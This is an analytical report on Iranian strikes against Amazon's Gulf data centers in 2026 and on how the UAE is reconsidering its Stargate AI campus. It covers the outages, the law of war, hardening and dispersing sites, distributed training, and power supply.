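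A second region nearby did not help much either. On 2 March the software company Kong was trying to move its services to the two working zones in Bahrain, but important AWS services there were not responding, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). A month later Kong called its Middle East outage "indefinite". The Bahrain and UAE regions have separate equipment, but both were within range of the same drones.

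### The customers and the advice to leave

The outage affected ordinary people through banking, payment and taxi apps. Christian lists three large banks among the companies affected: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. The payment companies Hubpay and Alaan also reported problems, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem went down. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming AWS. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reports that at least 25 AWS services were disrupted and 34 more degraded on 3 March.

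AWS had advised customers to change zones, but it soon began advising them to leave the region. By 2 March it was telling them to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". The next day it "strongly" recommended that all customers with workloads in its Middle East regions, including those whose systems were still running, move them at once to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. At the end of April it suspended the relevant billing in both regions.

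How well a customer weathered the attacks depended largely on whether it had a backup elsewhere and could legally use it. Careem moved to other regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday. Banks, hospitals and government agencies often could not, because data residency rules, meant to keep sensitive data under national control, required them to keep their data inside the country. In March, this left some of it within reach of Iranian drones. Christian writes that these customers had to wait out the failure, and expects that governments may eventually have to allow backups abroad.

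### The July strikes and the state of service

Service in AWS's Bahrain region got worse after the first strike. AWS says a second zone there was disrupted in April, which made the whole region unavailable. Customers' logs suggest that the problems began somewhat earlier. In one log, which IsDown (2026) copied on 24 March, a customer reported that another Bahrain zone was failing, and by 1 April MongoDB described its customers' systems in the region as "not operational". The second zone may have failed partly in March and completely in April. AWS has not explained what disrupted it.

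On 21 July, after the ceasefire had collapsed, the IRGC said it had attacked Amazon in Bahrain again. Tasnim, a news agency linked to the IRGC, claimed that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*. Bahrain's government confirmed that it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not confirm what they had hit. CNBC could not verify the claim at the time (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

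Satellite images later supported part of the claim of destruction. RT en Español's *IMÁGENES satelitales revelan los daños causados por un ataque iraní* (2026) describes damage at an AWS site in Zallaq and at a data center in Askar belonging to Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company. RT is a Russian state outlet and not a neutral source on this war, but CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) also reports that satellite images showed extensive damage to the AWS site, so Iran very probably hit it. The images don't establish that the site was destroyed, because they cannot show the state of the equipment indoors. The AWS cloud region also has three zones, so there is no single center whose destruction would destroy the region.

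Amazon declined to comment to CNN on the July attack. AWS posted nothing about Bahrain on its public log between 30 April and 15 September, and its September update mentions the March damage and the April disruption but not the July attack. CNN dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April, but this appears to be a mistake, since that is the date AWS posted that the region was unavailable.

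The July missiles interrupted little or no service, because AWS's Bahrain region had already been down for more than three months, but they may have done lasting harm. In April AWS expected to restore normal operations there within several months. In September it said that it had "exhausted every option" and could not recover data and systems held only in that region. AWS has not said whether the July strike made recovery impossible.

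The September update was slightly better for the UAE, where AWS gave up only on recovering what customers had kept solely in the first zone and said it was still working to recover the rest. But it now listed all three zones as affected, including the one that had kept running in March. AWS says most customers in both countries had already re-established their systems elsewhere, so only a minority had permanent losses. It has not published how many customers lost data or how much they lost.

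A day before that update, *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article on MSN, described a damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain as still mostly offline. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed its UAE and Bahrain regions as disrupted. It is replacing equipment in the UAE but has not published a completion date, and it has promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

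There have been no public reports of a strike on an AI data center since the beginning of September, although Iran has continued to attack the Gulf states. On 22 November an attack set fire to an industrial site in Bahrain, according to Outlook India's *Iran Attacks Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain said the site was civilian, while Iran said it had aimed at American military positions. The pause may mean that Iran has changed its priorities, or only that the most exposed American data centers were already out of action.

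### Iran's threats and its reasons

Early in the war, Iran's IRGC published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, an American data analysis company with military customers, CNN reports. In April it threatened American technology companies that operate in the Middle East, naming Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google among others, according to Nicol-Schwarz and Lim. Of these companies, only Amazon has publicly confirmed damage to its data centers. The threats still matter to the new projects because several of the companies named are partners in them.

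A more direct reason for concern about the Abu Dhabi campus is that G42, which leads it, was one of only two non-American companies on an IRGC target list, according to Responsible Statecraft. The article argues that G42 was listed because it sided with the United States over China.

The IRGC has given more than one reason for attacking Amazon. In July it said that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence, according to CNN. But *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the IRGC as calling the same attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of Iran's Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Iran could have acted for both reasons, but only the first, which concerns what the data center does, could make it a lawful target.

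Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft also cites press reports that American forces used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war with Iran. Claude runs on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Responsible Statecraft concludes that the cloud serving Gulf banks was processing targeting data at the same time.

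That conclusion is true of AWS as a company, but nobody has published evidence that it was true of the buildings Iran hit. AWS has regions in the United States reserved for government work, which would be a more natural place for targeting data. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain and could have found a local cloud region useful, but it is unknown whether it used this one. Iran may have unreleased intelligence, and Amazon is unlikely to discuss where its military customers keep their data.

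Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that a data center can hold military data while serving ordinary businesses, and that nobody can tell from the outside whether it does. He also said that, to Iran, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". Amazon's being American may explain the attacks better than military use does. Iran has also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist sites in the Gulf, and a strategy of causing economic pain would give it a reason to attack data centers whether or not they held military data.

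### What the law of war says

The law of war has no separate category for dual-use sites. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is either a military objective or civilian. It is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center that meets both conditions is a lawful target even if most of its customers are banks. The attacker must still take precautions, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

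Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the Protocol, but most governments accept these basic rules as binding on everyone. Under the rules, an attacker needs evidence about the particular building. A Pentagon contract with Amazon does not make every Amazon data center a military objective. If a site in the UAE was processing targeting data in March, Iran had a serious case for attacking it, but it would still have had to weigh the harm to civilians. Lawyers disagree on how far lost data and closed banking apps count as civilian harm.

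The July attack is harder to defend. The Bahrain region had been out of service for months, so even if it had once served the American military, attacking it again would probably have brought little advantage. Retaliation does not justify the attack, because the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Amazon's military work also does not explain the damage to Batelco's data center, unless that site also held equipment for American forces or Iran hit it by accident.

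The United States has also attacked an Iranian data center during the war, which CNN describes as a response to Iran's strikes. It is impossible to say whether the attack was lawful without knowing what the site did. But the attack will make it harder for Washington to argue that data centers should be off limits.

Iran's reasoning would also apply to the new AI campuses. Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, has a share of the same Pentagon contract as Amazon. If that is enough to make a company's data centers legitimate targets, the Abu Dhabi campus would be one even before it did any military work.

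### Cloud regions and AI campuses

The AWS sites mostly ran general cloud services. The affected services included Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, but also databases, storage, email and dozens of other ordinary business tools. The same attack would affect an AI campus differently, and in some ways less severely.

A cloud region has to serve its customers continuously, so when it fails, payments and taxi bookings can start failing within seconds. Training an AI model is a very long calculation that can be interrupted and resumed. The developer regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint and can restart from the latest one. If it saves every hour and a strike cuts the power, it loses up to an hour of work plus the time the site is down. A week's outage would be expensive and disruptive for the developer, but the public might not notice. The developer also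 needs to keep a copy of the checkpoint at another site, or it could lose the whole model, just as some AWS customers lost their data.

By the earlier estimates, each of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi would hold roughly $2.8 billion worth of chips and related equipment. A single drone strike could ruin much of that equipment if it caused a fire, a flood or a cooling failure. The buildings still had no chips in November, so a strike then would have cost the owners far less than one after the chips arrive.

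The campus may not have the advantages of training. The official announcement promoted Abu Dhabi partly for its closeness to much of the world's population. Distance hardly matters for training but affects how quickly users get answers, so at least part of the campus is meant to serve customers directly. That part would have the same weakness as the AWS regions, and more expensive chips. Its customers would need a second site outside the range of Iranian weapons, since buildings on one campus would be closer together than the AWS zones that failed. This helps explain why, as Reuters reported, the war made the UAE rethink how and where to build.

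## Protecting sites and spreading them out

Builders can protect a data center from air attack by hardening it, defending it or dispersing it. Hardening means building or altering a site so that an attack does less damage. Active defense means shooting down incoming drones and missiles or jamming their electronics. Dispersal means splitting the planned capacity among several sites far apart instead of building one campus. The UAE is considering all three for its AI campus, although dispersal makes active defense more expensive.

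Hardening is most useful against small drones, flying fragments and near misses, such as the drone that came down close to Amazon's site in Bahrain in March, and less useful against a direct hit from a heavy missile, unless the servers are deep underground. Even an underground data center needs some equipment on the surface. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a 100 MW building must release about 100 MW of heat through coolers that need outside air or water. Power lines and fiber-optic cables also need entry points. An attacker could stop the computers by destroying the coolers, although the chips, the most expensive part, would probably survive.

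Active defense covers the coolers and power lines too, but it rarely stops everything in a large attack. If Iran sends 20 drones at a site and the defenders have an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, there is a 64% probability that at least one gets through. Jamming can confuse drones that rely on satellite navigation or a radio link, but it does little against a ballistic missile, which can mostly guide itself without either.

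Spreading data centers out limits how much an attacker can destroy at once, though it doesn't make any one building safer. If the UAE split 4 GW equally among eight sites, losing one would remove an eighth of that capacity. But eight distant sites would each need their own interceptors, while a single campus can share the same ones. Iran could also choose to attack the least protected site.

Even if spread out, data centers in the UAE would all still be within range of Iranian weapons. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, named building abroad as one option, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. That could put the computers out of Iran's reach, but it would do little to build the industry the UAE government wants at home.

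### Reuters' account of the revised plan

Most public information about the UAE's new plan comes from a Reuters report of 11 September 2026. Its six anonymous sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the deliberations. They said Emirati officials began reviewing the plans soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbors. Four said the single 26-square-kilometer campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the UAE.

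An industry executive and another person briefed on the matter expected the first phase to continue as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Officials were considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Operators in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast, have mountains.

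Those mountains are closer to Iran than the Abu Dhabi site is, so defenders there would have less warning of an attack. But moving military data into the mountains would give the other sites a stronger claim to civilian status under the law of war, although Iran may not respect that claim.

Three sources said the redesign would include air defenses, with jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. Another said blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling were likely. The backups would protect against the kind of power and cooling loss that probably stopped many of Amazon's servers in March. But they would have to be well away from the main supply, since firefighters at the first Amazon site shut off the generators too.

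In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map that supposedly showed the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. The base's air defenses may give the campus some protection, but a missile aimed at the base could miss and hit the campus.

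Reuters could not establish how final the plan was or how it would affect costs and timing. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and the specifics were under review. It did not deny the plan, which suggests it had not ruled out moving the other 4 GW.

It is also unclear how much of the campus will stay where it is, because "first phase" can mean two things. Reuters uses it for the whole gigawatt of Stargate UAE, but in 2025 Khazna's chief executive used it for the first 200 MW, which he described as one of five phases. The UAE is reconsidering 4 GW if Reuters' sources meant the gigawatt, but it could be reconsidering as much as 4.8 GW if they meant only the two buildings that Khazna has now finished.

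### Reports and statements since September

By early December, neither the UAE government nor G42 had publicly confirmed or denied that the campus would become a network. Much of the later coverage repeated the Reuters report, sometimes with more certainty. Stan's (2026) headline, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, presented the change as already happening, but the article noted that The Next Web had not independently confirmed the plan. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) also relied on Reuters for the campus but added that Dubai may put parts of its new airport underground. This makes the underground data centers more plausible, since it suggests that planners elsewhere in the country are considering similar protection.

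*СМИ* (2026), the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Emirati officials had raised the idea of building data centers underground and placing anti-drone systems near computing sites. The Journal added that this would further increase the already enormous cost of construction. The summary supports Reuters's reporting on hardening and air defense, but it mentions no plan to split up the campus.

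According to the same summary, the UAE also made an exception to its data residency rules, letting some organizations move their data abroad while Amazon repaired its site. This was a much smaller step than building the country's AI capacity abroad.

Khazna's December announcement is the best evidence of where construction will happen next. According to Telecompaper's summary, crews were mobilizing for the project's next phase just as commissioning began on the first two buildings at the campus. That probably means more buildings at the original site, which would fit the broader reading of "first phase" as the whole gigawatt. The announcement is weak evidence about the remaining 4 GW, because Khazna would have to finish the first gigawatt first anyway.

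G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, spoke at the GITEX technology conference in Dubai that same week. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعمل على تطوير شبكات للذكاء الاصطناعي تمتد إلى الهند* (2026) reports that he described the UAE as building data center campuses and AI networks that extend to India. His reference to more than one campus is only a weak hint of dispersal, since Khazna already has sites elsewhere in the country. The article does not mention protection from attack.

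### What hardening would cost

According to the only published estimate, hardening features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers could add about 5 to 7% to costs. Fattah and colleagues attribute the estimate to Integrated Security Systems, which sells ballistic and blast-proof panels. The company would benefit if builders thought protection was affordable, so the real cost may well be higher.

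They also don't specify whether the 5 to 7% is a share of the cost of the building or of the whole data center, including its chips. The table applies the estimate to both. For the building alone, it uses the Saudi construction price of $10 million per megawatt. For the whole data center, it uses Epoch AI's $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW and the range of $30 billion to $38 billion for the full gigawatt.

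| Cost base | Added cost for 200 MW | Added cost for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling only | $100 million to $140 million | $500 million to $700 million |
| Whole data center, including chips | $380 million to $530 million | $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion |

The company more likely meant the lower figures, because walls and panels are part of construction and their price depends on the size of the building, not the price of the chips inside. If so, hardening would add only about 2% to the total cost of Stargate UAE.

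The estimate covers only some of the measures Reuters described, including walls and panels, which are among the cheaper ones. It excludes digging halls underground, buying and operating interceptors, and giving each of several sites its own backup systems and guards. It may also be too low for the two buildings Khazna has finished, since adding protection to an existing building usually costs more than including it in the design. Khazna has not disclosed how much protection it included during construction.

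### Training one model at several sites

Dispersal also makes some kinds of computing less efficient, especially training. When a developer trains a large AI model, many groups of chips usually work on copies of the model, each with different data. Each group calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The groups then combine their adjustments so that all the copies match before the next step. A training run can take hundreds of thousands of these steps.

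Chips on a single campus exchange these updates over short, very fast connections, but chips at different sites have to use long-distance fiber. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one update is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it takes 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second and 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second.

Whether that is a problem depends on how long the chips work between exchanges. Suppose two sites each compute for 10 seconds per step and then wait for the other's update. Over the slower link, the wait would be 16 seconds, so the chips would work 38% of the time. Over the faster link, they would work about 86% of the time. Adding sites makes the wait longer. If five sites passed their updates around a ring, a common method, each exchange over the slower link would take about 26 seconds.

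The distance between sites would hardly matter within the UAE. Light travels about 200 km through fiber in a millisecond, and the mountains of Fujairah are roughly 200 km from Abu Dhabi. The main constraint is the capacity of the links, which the UAE could increase by buying more fiber and equipment. It would also need more than one route between sites so that an attacker couldn't interrupt training by cutting a single cable.

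Researchers have also found ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining it with the others. If the two sites in the example combined their copies every 100 steps, they would wait 16 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of work, or less than 2% of their time, even over the slower link. However, the copies diverge before they are combined, which can make the final model worse.

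In 2025 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced the communication further in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. Their version sends the parameters in parts, compresses them, and lets the chips keep working during the transfer. They trained models with billions of parameters to a similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The same year, Charles and colleagues found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that DiLoCo's results improved predictably as models grew, and that a well-tuned version could beat ordinary training.

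These results are encouraging, but the models had far fewer than a trillion parameters, so it's unclear whether the method works as well for the largest models. DiLoCo has another advantage for builders in a war zone, because training in the original experiments could continue when some of the machines dropped out. With the ordinary method, all the sites wait for one another at every step, so losing one can halt the whole run until engineers remove it and restart from a saved copy.

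Companies have begun to link large sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected a new AI data center in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, about 1,000 km away, over a dedicated network to train models across both. That is several times the distance between likely sites in the UAE. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, Epoch AI concluded that a 10 GW training run over sites thousands of kilometers apart was feasible. But it expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because they are simpler to run.

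Dispersal would therefore make large training runs in the UAE more complicated and somewhat less efficient, but it would not rule them out. If the first gigawatt stays on one campus, it could also handle many training runs by itself. Dispersal would hurt a developer more if it wanted several gigawatts for a single model and was unwilling to rely on long-distance links.

### Answering requests from several sites

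Answering users' requests, called inference, is much easier to split across sites than training. Each site can keep complete copies of the model and answer requests independently. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which fits in the memory of one modern rack of AI chips, so even a fairly small site could hold many copies. A typical question and its answer are a few kilobytes of text, about a billionth the size of the training update.

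If an attack destroyed one site, the operator could send new requests to the others. Users might lose the answers in progress, but most would probably notice only a short interruption. This works only if the remaining sites have spare capacity, and an operator with more sites needs less of it. With two equal sites, each would have to stay half empty. With five, each could run at up to 80% of capacity, and with ten, at up to 90%.

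Some services need more than copies of the model. A bank's AI assistant also needs the bank's records, and if those are stored at only one site, the assistant fails when that site does. A second copy does not help if the same series of attacks reaches both, as some of Amazon's customers found in March. Wolde-Lule argues in *Datacentres are a great target and AZs don't help* that availability zones offer poor protection from physical attack and that companies should move computing to smaller sites nearer to users. Wolde-Lule is a director of a power equipment supplier that might profit from such a change, but the failure of two zones in the UAE supports the criticism of availability zones.

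The harm dispersal would do to the UAE's plans depends on whether its customers mainly want training or inference. According to Al Bayan, Xiao considers inference more important than training for spreading the benefits of AI. Xiao estimated that data centers in the UAE could reach nearly half of Africa in under 100 milliseconds, more than half of Europe in under 60 and Singapore in under 50. Moving a site 200 km within the country would change those times by only a few milliseconds, even counting the return trip. If inference is the main business, the UAE would lose little by spreading out its data centers, apart from the cost of building, guarding and powering more sites.

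### Whether it is still the same project

A network of separate sites could keep most of what the two governments announced in May 2025. The total would still be 5 GW, G42 would still build it, and American companies could still help operate it. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* described the campus as a platform from which American hyperscalers could serve nearly half the world's population with short delays, and a network would do that about as well.

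But the governments had also promised to put all 5 GW on one campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States, and that would no longer happen. If only the first gigawatt stayed, the site would have a fifth of its announced capacity, far less than the 6 GW campus that Humain plans at Al-Saad. Published figures for the site's area don't reliably show whether it has shrunk. Kamel gave 19.2 square kilometers, well below the 26 in the original announcement, but did so in December 2025, before the war.

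The 4 GW that may move was also the least definite part of the plan. In late 2025 G42 was still discussing it with American hyperscalers, and the US and the UAE had not finalized the deal to build the campus because of security concerns about the UAE's ties to China, as Maccioni reported. Relocating data centers that haven't been built is fairly cheap. It could even help G42 attract tenants, if the hyperscalers are more willing to rent space at several protected sites than on one campus that Iran has publicly threatened.

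The bigger problem with a network is that outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the UAE had kept its promise. Satellite images can show how many buildings are on a single campus, but a national total could include data centers that Khazna would have built anyway, such as its 100 MW site in Ajman or the 200 MW expansion for Microsoft. G42 could then reach 5 GW while adding less new capacity than it announced in 2025. G42 would have to publish a list of the sites that count toward the 5 GW, with the size of each, to rule this out.

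## The offer of land and abundant energy

Electricity is the main thing the Gulf states offer AI developers. They argue that developers in the United States and Europe are short of power and places to build, while the Gulf has gas, strong sun, empty desert and governments that can approve projects quickly. By this argument, developers can add capacity in the Gulf sooner or more cheaply than at home. *How the Gulf can power the AI revolution*, a 2025 opinion article in The National, based this case on the claim that it is "easier to move data than electrons".

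The Gulf states have plenty of energy, but they still have to build much of the infrastructure that delivers it to data centers as electricity. Before gas can power a data center, companies have to extract it, pipe it to a power station, and build the lines and transformers that connect the station to the site.

### The shortage elsewhere

Public opposition is worsening the shortage in the United States. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington think tank that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. In a second poll, local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that about 20% of planned data center projects worldwide could face delays unless grids improve. The United States imported 71% of its large power transformers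 in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait for them.

Washington has been opening federal energy sites and military bases to data center developers. Bazilian and Owens (2026) point out in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* that a developer with a site still has to obtain power, a grid connection, permits and financing. Developers in the Gulf must do the same, but one government controls most of those steps there. Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* describes Gulf governments handling energy policy, land and planning permission under a single national strategy.

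In April 2026, after the first strikes on Amazon, Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank still ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE third and fourth among the most attractive places to develop data centers. Virginia ranked first and Texas second. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes Virginia's power supply as severely constrained, but developers keep building there for its fiber networks and closeness to users. Sites that only train models need these less, and their developers are already looking for places that can supply power faster.

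### How much electricity 5 GW would use

If the full 5 GW campus ran constantly, it would use 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The UAE consumed 174.5 TWh in 2025, according to official figures in Energetica India's *UAE Renewable Energy Capacity Surges 63-Fold to 8.2 GW in a Decade* (2026). The campus would therefore use 25% as much as the whole country, which matches the quarter that Zanon reported. It would also use 70% as much as Dubai, which needed 62.6 TWh in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistics Booklet 2025* from DEWA, the city's utility.

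The site would use a quarter of current consumption if 5 GW covers the whole site and it runs at full power all year. If 5 GW covers only the computers, and cooling and other overhead add 30%, the total rises to 57 TWh, or about a third. If the whole site peaks at 5 GW but averages 80% of that, the total falls to 35 TWh, or a fifth.

The early stages are much easier to supply. The 200 MW that Khazna has finished would use at most 1.75 TWh a year before overhead. That is about 1% of national consumption, and less than the 3 TWh by which Dubai's electricity demand alone grew in 2025. The first full gigawatt would use 8.8 TWh a year, or 5% of national consumption.

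Wood Mackenzie's *Digital load, clean grid* forecasts that the UAE's data centers will use just over 6 TWh in 2030, about twice their 2025 consumption but less than Stargate UAE alone would use at full power. Wood Mackenzie either expects the first gigawatt to be late or partly empty in 2030, or left most of it out. Chambers adds that faster growth could require more gas turbines.

### The power plants for the campus

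The official announcement promised nuclear, solar and gas power without naming plants. Two plants under construction in Abu Dhabi are explicitly linked to AI data centers, and both are due in 2027.

The state-controlled utility TAQA is building the 1 GW Al Dhafra gas plant. EWEC, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's electricity, has agreed to take the plant's output for 24 years, and both companies say it will supply data center projects. MEES, an energy newsletter, puts the cost at $980 million and reports that the companies completed the financing in December 2025. The plant should start by May 2027, according to Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines*.

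The other is a solar plant that Masdar, the state renewable energy company, is building with EWEC. It combines 5.2 GW of panels with a 19 gigawatt-hour (GWh) battery to supply 1 GW day and night. That takes 24 GWh a day, which the panels can produce in the equivalent of 4.6 hours at full output. A full battery could supply 1 GW for 19 hours, which is enough for any night but not for several dusty days in a row.

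On 13 July, five days after Trump declared the ceasefire over, Masdar (2026) announced that 13 banks, including HSBC and BNP Paribas, had lent $5.1 billion toward the plant's $6.1 billion cost. In *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025), MEED had expected the financing by mid-2025, so it was about a year late, but most of the delay came before the war. Masdar still expects the plant to start operating in 2027. Norman (2026), in *Masdar reaches financial close on ‘round-the-clock’ hybrid solar project with 19GWh BESS*, considers AI data centers likely customers but notes that Masdar has announced no formal agreement to supply them.

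The two plants may provide less than 2 GW of dependable power. An industry source told MEED in *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) that the gas plant was meant to back up the solar plant, so the pair might supply little more than 1 GW in a week with little sun. That would be roughly enough to run Stargate UAE's computers but not their cooling, and it would leave nothing for the other four gigawatts.

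| Plant | Size | State of the project | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah, nuclear | 5.3 GW | Running and already serving other customers | In service |
| Al Dhafra, gas | 1 GW | Under construction | By May 2027 |
| Masdar's solar and battery plant | 1 GW continuous | Under construction | 2027 |
| Taweelah C, gas | 2.5 GW | At the bidding stage in April 2025 | Probably 2028 in EWEC's plans |
| Al Nouf, gas | 3.3 GW | Screening of bidders in April 2025 | Unclear |

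Barakah's four reactors generate about 40 TWh a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). That is less than the full campus would use, and homes and businesses already depend on it. EWEC could assign some of Barakah's output to the campus on paper, but other customers would then need power from elsewhere, probably gas. There has been no official announcement of more reactors, and the first one at Barakah took about eight years from the start of construction to grid connection.

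Most of the remaining power would therefore have to come from new gas plants or more solar plants with batteries. Before the campus existed, MEED's *Abu Dhabi plans 5GW gas-fired projects* (2024) reported that Abu Dhabi was considering about 5 GW of gas plants, mainly for AI. EWEC has since said it needs 2.6 GW of quick-starting gas turbines by 2027 and 2.5 GW of more efficient gas plants by 2028. These are partly meant to meet peak demand across the whole system, so not all of that capacity would be available to the campus.

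### Gas, land and the grid

Gas is less abundant in the UAE than its reputation suggests. The UAE consumed 2.7 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) of gas in 2024 but produced 2.2 quadrillion, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). Chambers notes that Qatar supplies gas for the UAE's power stations through the undersea Dolphin pipeline. Running 5 GW on efficient gas plants would take roughly another 0.27 quadrillion Btu a year, equal to more than half the existing shortfall. Simpler plants like Al Dhafra are quicker to build but burn almost 50% more gas for the same electricity.

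In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC approved a project that should produce 345 million cubic feet of gas a day from 2029, MEED reports. If all of it were usable and went to efficient power plants, it could support about 2.4 GW. But the UAE is building a terminal at Ruwais to export liquefied natural gas (LNG) from 2028, with a capacity about 1.75 times what the full campus would burn. The UAE can probably find enough gas for the campus, but it would have to import more or give up some export income.

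Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister and head of ADNOC, does not see reliance on oil and gas as a handicap. He called it "a catalyst" in The National's *AI growth to drive 500% surge in data centre power demand* (2026), published six weeks before the war. His view is reasonable for the first gigawatt, but it does not account for what the gas would earn if exported.

The claim about land is stronger. Masdar's plant covers 90 square kilometers, according to MEED's *Unlocking AI’s carbon conundrum*. Five such plants would cover 450 square kilometers, about 17 times the area of the campus but less than 1% of the emirate of Abu Dhabi. At the first plant's price, the five would cost about $30 billion. The data centers themselves would cost at least five times as much, at $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt.

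The grid gets less attention than the power plants. Abu Dhabi's energy program for AI, announced in April 2025, was worth $9.8 billion. Subtracting the current costs of the two plants leaves about $2.7 billion for transmission. The lines have to carry the power and cope with sudden changes in demand. Al Majalla's *Why AI is forcing a reassessment of the electricity sector* describes how a small disturbance can make data centers disconnect to protect their equipment, and how a blackout could follow if several disconnect or reconnect at once.

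The UAE's average load in 2025 was about 20 GW, so suddenly losing a 5 GW campus would remove a quarter of it. Spreading the data centers around the country, as the government is considering, would make a loss that large less likely but would require building power lines and substations in more places.

### Prices and waiting times

Industrial power in the Gulf is far cheaper than in Britain but only a little cheaper than in the United States. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* puts the price in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at 5 to 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, between a fifth and a seventh of the British average. That implies a British price of about 35 cents. The Next Web reports that British industrial power costs more than four times as much as American power, which would put the American price below 9 cents.

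The Next Web also gives a pre-war price of about 11 cents for Gulf markets, which would eliminate the saving over the United States. The lower range is more convincing for Abu Dhabi, because Climatescope (2025) gives a UAE average of just under 6 cents, and MEED gives about the same for electricity from Masdar's plant.

At a saving of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data center running all year would cost about $260 million less to power than in the United States. That is less than 1% of the cost of building and equipping it. Even the low estimate for hardening a data center of that size, $500 million to $700 million, would equal two to three years of savings. Most AI developers would benefit more from getting power a year earlier than from a slightly lower price.

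The Gulf had a stronger case on speed. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that the largest new data centers could wait up to seven years for a connection. In 2022 London's city government warned that large new developments in parts of west London might have to wait until 2035, although Britain has since reformed its grid connection queue. TAQA signed the power contract for Abu Dhabi's Al Dhafra plant in April 2025, and if the plant opens on time, it will start supplying electricity about two years later. Karen Young of Columbia University told MEED that other markets would struggle to match the UAE's ability to expand through state-owned plants and purchase agreements.

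The comparison is somewhat skewed in Abu Dhabi's favor because it sets one of the emirate's fastest projects against two of the most congested areas in the West. American developers can also avoid the queue by generating their own power. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is spending $2.8 billion on gas turbines, The Next Web reports. Turbine makers now have years of orders to fill, so Abu Dhabi's later gas plants may also have to wait for equipment.

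### Heat, water and attacks on power plants

Summer heat was a problem for Gulf data centers before the war and remains one. Cooling systems use the most electricity on the hottest afternoons, when air conditioning also raises demand across the country. The UAE therefore needs more generating capacity for the campus than the campus uses on average.

Water is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing 5 GW of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 180,000 cubic meters a day, roughly 8% of what Dubai's desalination plants can produce. Producing that much water with modern desalination would need less than 30 MW of power. Operators can also use dry coolers, which need very little water but more electricity. The bigger concern in wartime is that a data center cooled by evaporation depends on desalination plants,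 which have to be near the coast.

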